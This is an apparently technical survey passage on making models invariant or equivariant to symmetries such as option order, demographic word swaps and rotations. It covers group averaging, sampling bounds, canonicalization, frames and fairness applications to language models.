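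People also reveal their background in ways that no word list can capture. A dialect differs from the standard language in grammar and idiom, so it often can't be translated word for word. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) studied language models that grade the work of call-center staff. They varied 13 characteristics of the staff and their calls, covering identity, context and style of behavior, and counted how often the grade flipped. Telling the models explicitly to be fair helped only modestly. Swapping single words could express some changes of identity, but hardly a change in how someone behaves on the phone.

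For such cues, researchers usually test a finished model on pairs of prompts. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), for example, compares the responses of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B to prompts that differ in the user's identity. Such tests can cover any cue researchers can write into a prompt, but the results hold only for the prompts they used. In this audit, each model answered each prompt only once, so some differences between answers could be due to chance.

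A model that does well on a word-swap test can also get worse with later training. Demir and colleagues began with a version of Qwen3-4B that treated swapped prompts much alike but was not very helpful. Standard reinforcement learning made it more helpful but widened the gaps between its answers to swapped prompts. One cause was the reward model, which scored the same response higher when the prompt mentioned a man or a White person. The four remedies they tried slowed the widening but did not prevent it.

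Averaging would keep its guarantee through any such training, but the same training could change how the model reacts to names. Demir and colleagues also apply their remedies only to prompts where they judge race and gender to be irrelevant, and they label other prompts as ones where a good answer depends on race or gender. EquiLM instead imposes the same symmetry on every prompt.

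## The cost of exact averaging and what sampling still guarantees

Group averaging gives exact symmetry, but it runs the model once for every transformation in the group. A gender swap takes two runs. Averaging over every ordering of k answer options takes k! runs, which is 24 for four options and 3,628,800 for ten. At a tenth of a second per run, a single ten-option question would take about four days. Swapping gender, race and sexual orientation independently, with two demographic groups each, takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs for every word the model writes, and ten such attributes would take 1,024.

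A program can skip transformations that produce the same text, so the number of runs per generated word is the size of the prompt's orbit rather than the size of the group. A prompt without gendered words needs only one run per generated word until the model writes a gendered word. Skipping duplicates doesn't help with ten different options, because all 3,628,800 orders are different prompts.

### Cyclic shifts

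Averaging over only the cyclic shifts, which move options from the front of the list to the back, takes k runs instead of k!. The shifts form a group, so the averaging proof applies, but it guarantees invariance only to shifts. For example, the shifts of ABCD are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Swapping the first two options gives BACD, whose shifts are BACD, ACDB, CDBA and DBAC. The two lists have no order in common, so their averages may differ.

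Suppose a model gives option A a score of 1 when A stands directly before B, and 0 otherwise. Over the cyclic shifts of ABCD, the scores are 1, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.75. Over the cyclic shifts of BACD, the scores are all 0. Averaging over all 24 orders would give 0.25 whatever the starting order.

Shifts completely remove bias that adds a bonus to an option's score based only on its place in the list, because every option receives every bonus once and the bonuses cancel out. They don't remove the effects of an option's neighbours. Hanna and Feng's test also used only rotations of the options, so a model could pass it and still change its answer when two options trade places.

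### Splitting a product of groups

Baltaji, Basu and Varshney found a cheaper construction for several independent symmetries, which they describe in *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks*. Suppose a model scores job applications, and the score should not depend on words for gender (group G₁) or race (group G₂). Their method then amounts to

F(x) = ½ [A₂(c₁(x)) + A₁(c₂(x))].

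In the first term, c₁ rewrites the application with a standard gender and leaves race unchanged, and A₂ averages the model's scores over the race swaps. In the second term, c₂ standardizes race and A₁ averages over gender. If we swap the gender words in x, c₁(x) stays the same, so the first term doesn't change. The input to A₁ changes, but A₁ averages over that swap, so the second term doesn't change either. The same argument applies to race swaps.

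The formula takes |G₁| + |G₂| runs instead of |G₁| × |G₂|. (The paper's introduction gives N times the sum for N groups, but the formula requires only the sum.) With two swaps, both counts are four. With three swaps, the formula takes six runs instead of eight, and for the largest group in the paper's image experiments, a product of groups with 2, 3, 5 and 7 members, it takes 17 instead of 210.

The method needs a group that splits into such factors and a way to standardize the input for each factor separately. For an equivariant output, the order in which two factors act on it must also not matter. Reorderings of a list fail the first condition. The only way to split the reorderings of ten options is into the 1,814,400 that consist of an even number of swaps and a group of two elements, which saves just under half the runs.

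The saving also changes which inputs the model is run on. If the standard applicant is a Black man, the program scores a White woman's application by running the model on versions about a Black man, a White man and a Black woman, but never on one about a White woman. The result is still exactly symmetric, but it doesn't reflect the model's output for that combination.

Combining the terms creates another problem for equivariant outputs, because the program must make each term's output symmetric under the swaps that term standardized away. Suppose that after a prompt about a man, averaging over gender alone gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.06. The terms for race and sexual orientation discard the prompt's gender, so each splits the same total evenly and gives both pronouns 0.33. The mean of the three terms is 0.42 for "he" and 0.24 for "she", so the gap is a third of what it was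 with averaging over gender alone.

GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 nevertheless rose only slightly, from 23.86 without averaging to 24.64 with all eight runs and 24.88 with the method that needs less compute. Both methods reduced the differences in regard between demographic groups, including groups defined by combinations of gender, race and sexual orientation. Baltaji and colleagues acknowledge that their construction, unlike full averaging, cannot approximate every equivariant function.

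### One random transformation

When the group is too large for any of this, a program can sample from it. What the sample guarantees depends on how the program uses it:

| Method | Runs per input | Guarantee for equivalent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole group | size of the group | the same output |
| One fresh random transformation | 1 | the same probability of each output |
| Average over m fresh random transformations | m | close outputs, with high probability |
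| Average over m random transformations, chosen once | m | a small error on average over inputs |

The method that needs the least computation draws one transformation g uniformly at random from the group and returns f(gx). If the input is hx, for any h in the group, it returns f(ghx), and gh is also equally likely to be any member of the group. The output therefore has exactly the same probability distribution for x and hx, which is called *invariance in distribution*.

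A model might pick Paris in 18 of the 24 orders of a question's four options and Lyon in the other six. If the program shuffles the options randomly before each run, every user has a 75% chance of getting Paris, whatever order they typed. However, two users have a 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% chance of getting different answers, even if they typed exactly the same question. Shuffling guarantees the same long-run frequencies for every order, but not that any two answers will match.

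The same trick satisfies the fairness equation that EquiLM was built for. The program flips a coin, and on heads it swaps the gendered words in the prompt, lets the model write its whole answer and swaps the words back. If P is the original model, the probability of the continuation X₂ after the prompt X₁ becomes

P′(X₂ | X₁) = ½ [P(X₂ | X₁) + P(gX₂ | gX₁)].

Replacing X₁ and X₂ by gX₁ and gX₂ only swaps the two terms, so P′(gX₂ | gX₁) = P′(X₂ | X₁). The method needs one run and no access to the model's probabilities, so it would work with commercial models. Like EquiLM, it has trouble with words such as "her".

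The draw doesn't have to be uniform. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance*, return g f(g⁻¹x) and let the probability p of drawing g depend on the input, provided that

p(g | x) = p(hg | hx) for every g and h in the group.

On the input hx, drawing hg gives hg f(g⁻¹h⁻¹hx) = h(g f(g⁻¹x)), which is h applied to the output from drawing g on x. The condition makes these two draws equally likely. Kim and colleagues trained a small equivariant network jointly with the main model to produce these probabilities.

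In one test, an image transformer had to find the nodes of a hidden pattern in graphs with up to 188 nodes. With uniformly random node orders, it classified 77.0% of the nodes correctly from one sampled order and 83.2% from ten. With orders drawn from a learned distribution, it reached 85.9% from one and 86.0% from ten. The learned distribution probably did better because it produced more consistent orders, so the transformer didn't have to handle every possible one. When the task involved only five particles, which can be ordered in 120 ways, uniformly random orders worked almost as well as learned ones.

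### An average over fresh samples

To make individual outputs agree, the program can draw m transformations and average the results. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the m draws are independent, the probability that the sample average differs from the full group average by t or more is at most

2 exp(−2mt²).

Suppose we want the outputs for two equivalent inputs, x and hx, to be within 0.1 of each other with probability 99%. Both have the same full average, F(x) = F(hx), so it is enough for each sample average to be within 0.05 of it. We can allow each of them a 0.5% chance of failure, which gives a total of at most 1%:

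2 exp(−2m × 0.05²) ≤ 0.005, so m ≥ ln(400) / 0.005 ≈ 1,199.

About 1,200 runs per input are therefore enough. This number doesn't depend on the size of the group, so it is the same for ten options, twenty, or a group with infinitely many members. For ten options, exact averaging would take about 3,000 times as many runs. For four options, exact averaging is better because it takes only 24 runs.

If the program makes separate draws for the two inputs, we can apply the inequality directly to the difference between their averages, and 530 runs are enough. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of runs required, whereas reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% in the first calculation only increases it from 1,199 to about 2,120.

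The guarantee holds for any pair of inputs chosen before the draws, even by an attacker who knows the model perfectly. It does not hold for all pairs at once, and among a thousand pairs we should expect up to about ten failures. Close scores can also lead to different decisions. If the program accepts applications that score above 0.5, averages of 0.48 and 0.53 give opposite decisions. When both averages are within 0.05 of the full average, the decisions can differ only if the full average is within 0.05 of the threshold.

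### One fixed subset for every input

Drawing new transformations for each evaluation makes the model random, so the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Drawing the transformations once and reusing them for every input makes the model deterministic, but it no longer has a symmetry guarantee for each input. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) analyze the guarantee that remains in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*.

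They define an *averaging scheme* as a set of weights ω(g) that add up to 1, one for each transformation in a finite group. Applied to a model f, the scheme gives

F(x) = Σ ω(g) f(gx), summing over every g in G.

The size of the scheme is the number of weights that are not zero, which is the number of runs it needs. To measure the asymmetry of a model, they take the square of f(x) − f(gx) and average it over all inputs and all transformations. Call the result D(f). A scheme can then meet one of three standards for every f in some class of functions:

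- *Exact symmetry* requires F to be invariant.
- *Weak approximate symmetry* requires D(F) ≤ ε D(f), so with ε = 0.1 the scheme removes at least 90% of the asymmetry.
- *Strong approximate symmetry* requires the average of (F(x) − F(gx))² over inputs to be at most ε D(f) for each g separately.

The *averaging complexity* of a standard is the size of the smallest scheme that meets it. The weak and strong approximate standards are nearly interchangeable, because any scheme that meets the weak one with ε also meets the strong one with 4ε.

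Exact invariance can require averaging over every member of the group. Suppose the transformed copies of some input x are all different, and the function class contains an f that equals 1 at x and 0 at the other copies. In the sum F(hx) = Σ_g ω(g) f(ghx), only the term with gh = e is nonzero, so F(hx) = ω(h⁻¹). If F is invariant, the weights must all be equal, and since they add up to 1, none can be zero.

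Tahmasebi and Weber prove that exact symmetry can take |G| runs even for much simpler functions. They start with a finite-dimensional space of functions that the group maps to itself, and assume that every transformation except the identity changes at least one function in it. They then add all products of up to K of these functions. Once K is large enough, the averaging complexity of exact symmetry is |G|. For reorderings of d numbers, starting from linear functions, K = d(d + 1)/2 − 1 is enough. With ten numbers, exact symmetry for all polynomials of degree up to 54 therefore takes 10! = 3,628,800 runs.

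Some condition of this kind is necessary, because simple classes can require averaging over far fewer orders. For a linear function w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, averaging over the d cyclic shifts gives the sum of the weights times the sum of the inputs, divided by d. This average is invariant to all d! orders, although it uses only d of them.

Approximate symmetry is far cheaper for every class. Tahmasebi and Weber draw n transformations uniformly at random and give them equal weights. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this scheme meets the weak standard if

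n ≥ (8/3) · ln(2|G|/δ) / ε.

For ten options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 545 orders. Going from ten options to twenty multiplies the computation for exact averaging by about 670 billion, while the random scheme needs only 1,271 orders. The logarithm appears because one set of transformations must work for every function in the class, which Hoeffding's inequality does not guarantee. For some groups, the logarithm is unavoidable. For example, the group that flips the signs of d numbers independently has 2ᵈ members, and any scheme with ε below 1 needs at least d of them, because fewer cannot generate the whole group.

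D averages over inputs, so this guarantee allows a scheme to remove 90% of the total asymmetry and still leave a large error on a particular prompt. For example, if a model gives one question a score of 1 in exactly the 545 orders the program uses for it and 0 in the other 3,628,255, the program returns 1, while the full average is 0.00015. An attacker who knows the subset can search for such inputs, whereas fresh draws would leave no fixed subset to target. Tahmasebi and Weber note that a bound for every input and every function at once is impossible in general with so few transformations.

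The theorem also requires the weights to be the same for every input. Without that condition, the lower limit would not hold, because canonicalization achieves exact symmetry in a single run by putting all the weight on one transformation chosen for each input.

Tahmasebi and Weber tested averaging over random subsets on a small network that learned a function of 20 numbers from 50,000 examples. The true function depends only on the numbers' absolute values, so it is invariant to all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of sign flips. They trained the network normally, then averaged its outputs over random subsets of 1 to 1,024 combinations at test time. The error fell as the subset grew, and 32 combinations gave most of the improvement. This shows that averaging improves accuracy, but it tests the symmetry bound only indirectly, because they measured error against the true function rather than how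 much the averaged output changed when the input's signs were flipped.

### Exact invariance in polynomial time

The linear cost applies to averaging the outputs of a finished model. Regression can avoid it by imposing the symmetry while fitting the function. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time*, did this for kernel regression, which in their version fits a weighted sum of fixed functions:

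f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wᵣφᵣ(x).

The function f is a weighted sum of functions φ, chosen so that transforming x turns each φ into a linear combination of the same functions. Each transformation g then acts on the weights w as a matrix D(g), and f is invariant to g exactly when D(g)w = w. These equations are linear, so a computer can solve them quickly.

The equations also don't have to be imposed for every g. If f is invariant to g₁ and to g₂, then f(g₁g₂x) = f(g₂x) = f(x), so it is also invariant to their product. It is therefore enough to impose the equations for a *generating set*, whose products give the whole group. Every finite group has a generating set with at most log₂|G| members, because adding a member that the existing ones can't produce at least doubles the number of transformations the set can produce. For example, a swap of the first two items and a cyclic shift generate all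 the reorderings of a list.

The function 1x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₃ has weights (1, 2, 6) estimated from data. Invariance to the swap requires the first two weights to be equal, and invariance to the shift requires all three to be equal. The closest weights that satisfy both are (3, 3, 3), which make the function invariant to all six orders. Averaging over only "do nothing", the swap and the shift does not give an invariant function, because the weights (1, 2, 6), (2, 1, 6) and (6, 1, 2) average to (3, 1.33, 4.67), which are not all equal.

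The algorithm first estimates each weight as the average of y φ(x) over the data, where y is the observed value. It then finds the nearest weights that satisfy the equations. It runs in time polynomial in the number of examples, the dimension of the data and log |G|. For smooth target functions, its error shrinks at the same rate as that of ordinary kernel regression, which does not guarantee invariance.

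This leaves out infinite groups such as the set of all rotations, which no finite set can generate. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the generating set with random transformations. Its program tracks which lists of weights satisfy the equations so far. It repeatedly draws a random transformation and a random list from those remaining, and if the transformation changes the list, it adds the corresponding equation. Each new equation removes at least one dimension from the space of remaining lists, so r weights need at most r equations.

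The transformations that leave a given list unchanged form a subgroup, and a subgroup smaller than the whole group contains at most half of it. So if a list is not yet invariant, each random draw has at least a one-half chance of changing it, which reveals the problem. With high probability, the result is exactly invariant to the whole group, however large. Random draws can give exact symmetry because the program uses them as equations to solve instead of averaging over them.

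The 2026 paper also covers the case where the symmetry is not known in advance. The program draws transformations from a known finite group, fits the function with and without invariance to each, and keeps those that do not noticeably increase the error on held-out data. The proof requires that the true symmetry group make up a reasonable share of the known group, and that the target function not be nearly invariant to any other transformation.

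Neither algorithm can repair a pretrained network. In kernel regression, the output is linear in the weights, so one finite set of linear equations ensures invariance for every input. In a deep network, the output depends on the weights through many nonlinear layers, so requiring f(gx) = f(x) for all x is no longer a linear condition on them. Refitting only the last, linear layer doesn't work either, because the method would need the features φ(gx) to be fixed combinations of the features φ(x), which an ordinary network's features are not.

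Training an invariant network from scratch has no comparable guarantee. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a model of learning that includes gradient descent with noisy estimates, some graph networks with a single round of message passing between nodes take exponentially many steps to learn, even though the learner knows the symmetry. For yes-or-no functions of n bits, invariance to cyclic shifts reduces the lower bound only from about 2ⁿ steps to about 2ⁿ/n. These bounds don't apply to the kernel algorithms because those algorithms assume that a modest number of fixed functions can approximate the target well.

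## Mapping equivalent inputs to one canonical form

Canonicalization avoids the extra computation of averaging by running the model only once, on the *canonical form* that a rule c picks from the input's orbit. The difficulty is finding a rule that picks the same form for every member of the orbit.

Some rules are easy. If the input is a list of numbers whose order doesn't matter, c can sort it, so the model receives (2, 5, 9) for both (5, 2, 9) and (9, 5, 2). If the model should return a score for each number, the program records each number's original position and returns the scores to those positions.

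A simple rule can also handle an infinite group. A *point cloud* is a set of points in space, such as a laser scan of a chair. Moving the chair across the room adds the same vector t to every point x, and a program can't average over infinitely many possible moves. It can subtract the mean m of all the points, though. The move also adds t to the mean, so the centred points stay the same:

(x + t) − (m + t) = x − m.

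If the output is itself a position, the program adds m back at the end.

### Letting a network choose the form

It is less obvious which way up a rotated image should go. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, train a small network to decide. Let h(x) be the transformation that the small network assigns to the input x, and f the main model. The combined model is

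F(x) = h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹x).

The inverse h(x)⁻¹ transforms the image to its canonical form, f processes the result, and h(x) transforms the output back. If the output should be invariant, such as a label, the program skips the last step.

The construction works if h is equivariant, h(gx) = g h(x). The input to f is then the same for x and gx:

h(gx)⁻¹gx = (g h(x))⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹x.

Therefore F(gx) = g h(x) f(h(x)⁻¹x) = g F(x). We still need an equivariant network, but only for the easier task of choosing an orientation, and the main model f can have any architecture.

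In the *direct form*, h is a network with symmetric layers. For images and a group of n rotations, it works as follows:

1. Run a shallow group-convolutional network on the image to get one map per orientation.
2. Average each map over all positions, which leaves one score per orientation.
3. Let h(x) be the orientation with the lowest score.
4. Turn the image back by h(x) and run f on the result.

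Rotating the image by one step shifts the n scores one place around the cycle. The lowest score shifts with them, so h(gx) = g h(x).

The *optimization form* doesn't need any symmetric layers. It uses an ordinary network E that returns a single number, the energy, for an image:

1. Compute E(g⁻¹x) for every g in the group.
2. Let h(x) be the g that gives the lowest energy.
3. Run f on h(x)⁻¹x.

Suppose the energy function E assigns 0.2 to an upright image and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 to its other three orientations. Whichever of the four the program receives, it compares the same four images and passes the upright one to f because it has the lowest energy. The same proof works for any group because x and gx have the same orbit, but it requires that only one image in the orbit has the lowest energy.

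Kaba and colleagues tested both forms on the rotated handwritten digits that Cohen and Welling had used. All the canonicalized versions use the ordinary network in the first row as their main model.

| Network | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4.90 |
| Ordinary network, trained on randomly rotated digits | 3.30 |
| Symmetric layers, 4 rotations | 2.28 |
| Canonicalization by a fixed rule (main axis of the digit) | 3.35 |
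| Direct form, 4 rotations, h left untrained | 3.91 |
| Direct form, 4 rotations | 2.41 |
| Direct form, 64 rotations | 1.99 |
| Optimization form | 3.35 |

The untrained h had random weights but was just as equivariant as the trained one, so its higher error shows that some canonical forms are more useful to the main model than others. The optimization form did worse than the direct form because its gradient descent sometimes got stuck where the energy was flat.

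The extra network adds little running time. A standard point-cloud network took 23 seconds to classify a test set of 3D shapes, or 25 seconds with a canonicalizer in front. A version with symmetric layers throughout took 39 seconds.

Kaba and colleagues also name two limitations. Some images, such as some from astronomy or biology, may have no meaningful upright position. Also, nothing guarantees that h is smooth, so a small change in the image could greatly change the input to f. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) describes an alternative that guarantees continuity.

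### Inputs that are symmetric themselves

The equivariance condition on h can't hold for every input. Take a picture of a plus sign, and let g be a quarter-turn. The turn changes nothing, so gx = x and h(gx) = h(x). Equivariance also requires h(gx) = g h(x), so

g h(x) = h(x), and therefore g = e.

A quarter-turn leaves a plus sign unchanged, so an equivariant h could exist for that input only if the quarter-turn were the identity, which it is not. For the same reason, no equivariant h exists for any input whose stabilizer has more than one member. In the direct form, the problem appears as a tie, because all four orientations of the plus sign get the same score.

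For invariant outputs this does no harm. Whichever orientation the program picks, turning the plus sign back gives the same picture. Kaba and colleagues therefore require only *relaxed equivariance*, which allows h(gx) = g s h(x) for some s in the stabilizer of x. The canonical form is still the same:

h(gx)⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹s⁻¹g⁻¹gx = h(x)⁻¹s⁻¹x = h(x)⁻¹x.

The last step holds because s, and hence s⁻¹, leaves x unchanged.

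Canonicalization gives a weaker guarantee for equivariant outputs, which now satisfy only F(gx) = g s F(x) for some s that leaves x unchanged. In the earlier example, two identical agents must pick different actions, and a deterministic equivariant policy cannot make them do so. A central controller could sort the agents by what they observe, break ties by their place in the list, and run an ordinary network on the sorted list. That network can return (A, B), which wins every time. Kaba and colleagues call this freedom "a feature rather than a bug", because an equivariant function can never break a symmetry of its input.

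For other tasks, treating identical items differently is a bug. If the list contains two identical job applications, the same program can score the first one higher than the second, and swapping them would swap their scores. Exact equivariance would require the two scores to be equal.

*A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the stabilizer problem by defining the canonical form as an input rather than a transformation. For example, a list with two equal numbers has two reorderings that sort it but only one sorted list.

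### Frames

Sometimes a rule narrows down the canonical form without settling it, and the program can average over the candidates that are left. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, call a set of transformations T(x) that depends on the input a *frame* if T(gx) = gT(x), meaning that transforming the input by g multiplies every member of the set by g. The model is then

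F(x) = (1/|T(x)|) · Σ f(k⁻¹x), summing over every k in T(x).

For the input gx, the sum runs over gk instead of k, and each term is f((gk)⁻¹gx) = f(k⁻¹x). These are the same terms as before, so F is exactly invariant. The whole group is always a frame, and using it gives group averaging. A frame with one member gives canonicalization.

Suppose a two-dimensional point cloud consists of (4, 0), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the output should not depend on rotations or reflections. The points spread out most along the horizontal axis. Given any rotated copy of the cloud, a program can find this long axis and make it horizontal. But the axis doesn't determine a direction, so the farthest point may end up on the right or the left. The short axis can likewise point up or down, which leaves four transformations to average over instead of infinitely many. In three dimensions, the same method leaves eight,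 or four if the output only needs to be invariant to rotations.

In this cloud, flipping up and down only swaps the last two points. If f ignores the order of the points, two of the four runs are duplicates. Ma and colleagues prove that the number of distinct inputs in a frame is always its size divided by the size of the stabilizer, here 4/2 = 2. A program can therefore average over the distinct inputs only. This can save a lot of work, because if m numbers in a list are equal, m! reorderings sort it and all of them produce the same list.

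The rule fails when the points are spread equally along both axes, as the corners of a square are. Puny and colleagues point out that such point clouds are rare, but near them a tiny change in the points can rotate the axes by a large angle.

Kaba and colleagues compared their method with this frame on predicting the motion of five charged particles. With similar main networks, the mean squared error was 0.0057 with the frame and 0.0043 with a learned canonical form. An untrained canonicalizer gave 0.0085, so here too the gain came from learning which form to use.

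### Between one copy and all copies

Group averaging gives every transformed copy the same weight, while canonicalization gives one copy all of it. Basu, Katdare and colleagues allow anything in between. For a pretrained model M, their *λ-equitune* computes

F(x) = Σ λ(gx) g⁻¹M(gx) / Σ λ(gx), summing over every g in G,

where λ assigns a positive weight to each copy. The weight depends only on the copy itself, so it stays with that copy whichever member of the orbit the user enters. The proof for plain averaging therefore still works. If λ is always 1, the formula is equi-tuning. If λ is 1 for the copy with the best score and 0 for the rest, it is *equizero*, which is the optimization form with a score based on M's own output.

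Without fine-tuning, plain averaging on SCAN counted bad copies as much as good ones, and the weights address this weakness. Basu and colleagues found the same problem in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP became much less accurate when they rotated its images by multiples of 90 degrees, so averaging over the four orientations includes ones it handles badly.

The commands of SCAN show how much the weights matter. For each command, equizero ran the trained LSTM on the original and on the swapped version, and kept the output to which the LSTM gave the higher probability. A command such as "jump twice" could then go through as "run twice", which the LSTM had learned. None of the models in this table had any fine-tuning:

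| Test | LSTM alone | Plain average | Equizero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add Jump | 0.0% | 7.1% | 75.2% |
| Around Right | 0.4% | 28.2% | 81.7% |

After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, plain averaging was slightly better than equizero. Equizero picks the best copy, an abrupt choice with no exact gradient, so training has to approximate one.

Equizero also depends on a good score. On rotated photographs, Basu and colleagues had two standard image classifiers keep the orientation they were most confident about. This did worse than plain averaging, presumably because a classifier can be confident but wrong about a sideways image. Weighting the orientations with a small trained network did better than both.

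In a test with GPT-2, equizero scored texts with the regard classifier and kept the more positive version. The resulting texts were more positive and treated the demographic groups alike. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the same classifier both selected and graded the texts.

Neither method saves computation compared with averaging, because the program has to run M on every copy before it can identify the best one. With one version of CLIP and four rotations, plain averaging and equizero each took about 14 seconds on the same test, and λ-equitune took 23.5 seconds.

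### Canonical forms that a pretrained model knows

To keep the saving in compute, a small separate network has to choose a copy that the large model handles well. Invariance doesn't ensure this. A canonicalizer that rotates every photograph until it is upside down is invariant, but a model trained on upright photographs will do badly on its output.

Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, found that this happens in practice. They put a learned canonicalizer in front of ResNet50, an image classifier pretrained on upright photographs, and trained the two together on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Even after training, the canonicalizer could leave similar photographs in different orientations. At the start of training it also rotated images at random, so the classifier was trained on orientations it would never need.

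Their remedy is a penalty, the *canonicalization prior*, which adds −log p(e | x) to the loss for each training image x. Here p(e | x) is the probability that the canonicalizer assigns to leaving the image as it is. This is enough to fix rotated images too, because if h(x) = e for an upright photograph, equivariance gives h(gx) = g for every rotated copy, and the program turns each copy back upright.

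The table shows accuracy on upright test images and on test images in eight orientations, 45 degrees apart:

| ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 | Upright | Eight orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.8% | 44.9% |
| Fine-tuning on randomly rotated images | 80.2% | 74.1% |
| Learned canonicalization | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Learned canonicalization with the prior | 83.4% | 82.1% |

The prior recovered most of the accuracy that canonicalization had lost on upright images. The last two rows should have the same accuracy in both columns. The small differences arise because rotating a pixel grid by 45 degrees blurs the image slightly.

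With quarter-turns, which only rearrange pixels, canonicalization made scores on upright and rotated images nearly the same. Mondal and colleagues applied the method to two models that outline objects in photographs, and trained only the canonicalizer. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), with 641 million parameters, scored 62.3 out of 100 on upright images and 58.8 averaged over four orientations. Adding a canonicalizer with 1.9 million parameters brought both scores to 62.1 and increased inference time by 7.3%.

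MaskRCNN, an older model, scored 45.6 on upright images and 27.7 over four orientations. With a canonicalizer of 0.2 million parameters, it scored 35.8 on both. The symmetry was perfect, but the small network often misjudged which way up a photograph was, so the upright score fell by about ten points. With the larger canonicalizer, MaskRCNN scored 44.5 on both.

*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (Panigrahi and Mondal, 2024) uses the optimization form instead, so the scoring network can be an ordinary pretrained one. The program runs this network on all four orientations of the input, and the large model only on the one that scores best. SAM averaged 62.30 over the four orientations with this method, compared with 62.32 for the original model on upright images, and inference took only 1.3% longer. The proof requires a single best orientation, and the training loss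 only encourages this, by pushing the network's outputs for different orientations apart. An exact tie between orientations that give different images is unlikely, and a program could break it by comparing their pixels.

A canonicalizer can also be corrected after training. *RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the canonicalizer's chosen transformation h(x) on the right by a correction r, which moves arbitrary canonical forms to the orientations common in the data. For a fixed r, the result is still equivariant, because h(gx)r = g h(x)r.

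### Searching at test time

One can also search at test time for a familiar-looking version of each input, without training a canonicalizer. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) transform an image in different ways and keep the version that large pretrained models score as most likely. They report that this matches or beats the trained canonicalizer of Mondal and colleagues, even on the transformations that canonicalizer was trained for, and they describe the invariance as approximate.

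In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) take their energy function from research on out-of-distribution detection, which measures how unlike the training data an input is. They compared about twenty such scores and nine search methods. The best scores measured the distance between the classifier's internal features for an image and its features for training images. The best search method overall tried random transformations and then improved the most promising ones by gradient descent, with a budget of 60 evaluations per image.

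One test used photographs of objects that had been cut out, rotated and pasted onto new backgrounds. ResNet-50 classified 48.0% of them correctly. Averaging its predictions over 16 rotations gave 54.9%, and choosing the best of 17 angles by feature distance gave 60.7%. Choosing the angle by a score based on the classifier's final outputs gave only 48.3%.

On four other datasets, Lindner and colleagues applied random rotations to the test data, and on the first three also stretching and shearing. Their method had the highest accuracy on the transformed data of all the methods without retraining, but a network trained on transformed examples did much better:

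| Dataset | Test-time search: original | Test-time search: transformed | Retrained: original | Retrained: transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.1% | 89.8% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 64.4% | 56.1% | 83.2% | 82.1% |
| TU Berlin (sketches) | 34.0% | 28.1% | 42.4% | 40.7% |
| ModelNet10 (3D shapes) | 60.6% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 83.9% |

Apart from resampling errors, an exactly invariant classifier would score the same on original and transformed data. The search scored differently on the two, and Lindner and colleagues say that they give up the formal guarantee. The proof for the optimization form assumes that the program compares the same candidates for every member of an orbit, which this search does not do. Its 17 angles are a little over 20 degrees apart, so two copies of a photograph that differ by 10 degrees have no candidates in common. The classifier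 may then receive two different images and give two different answers.

Limiting the search range causes a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues let the program rescale an image by factors between 1/1.8 and 1.8. These factors don't form a group, because enlarging by 1.8 twice gives 3.24, which is outside the range. If one copy of a drawing is 1.8 times too large and another is 1.8 times too small, the only size that both searches can reach is the original one. If a slightly smaller drawing scores best, the two searches end at different sizes.

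The search can also harm images that need no correction. Lindner and colleagues therefore add a gate that leaves an image unchanged if its score is already below a threshold. This preserved most of the accuracy on untransformed data, but it would break exact invariance even if the search were perfect. The gate may leave both an upright digit and a copy tilted by five degrees unchanged, so the classifier receives two different inputs. A program that must be provably invariant can omit the gate and use a small finite group, such as the four quarter-turns, so that it can compare every candidate.

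## Why a continuous canonical form often cannot exist

A canonical form makes a model treat every member of an orbit alike, but it can also make the model treat two nearly identical inputs very differently. Suppose a program receives two points in the plane in arbitrary order, sorts them by horizontal coordinate, and then runs a model that returns the height of the first point. For the points (0, 5) and (0.001, 1), the output is 5. If (0, 5) moves to (0.002, 5), the sorted order reverses and the output drops to 1, although the point moved by only 0.002. The invariance is still exact, because the order in which the program receives the points doesn't affect either output.

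A canonicalization c is *continuous* if c(x′) approaches c(x) whenever x′ approaches x. If c and the model f are both continuous, so is the combination f(c(x)). Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove the converse, that if c jumps at some input x, there is a continuous f for which f(c(x)) jumps too, such as one that equals 1 at c(x) and falls to 0 a short distance away. A model that already ignores the order of the points gives the same result however they are sorted, so it is not affected, but it does not need canonicalization.

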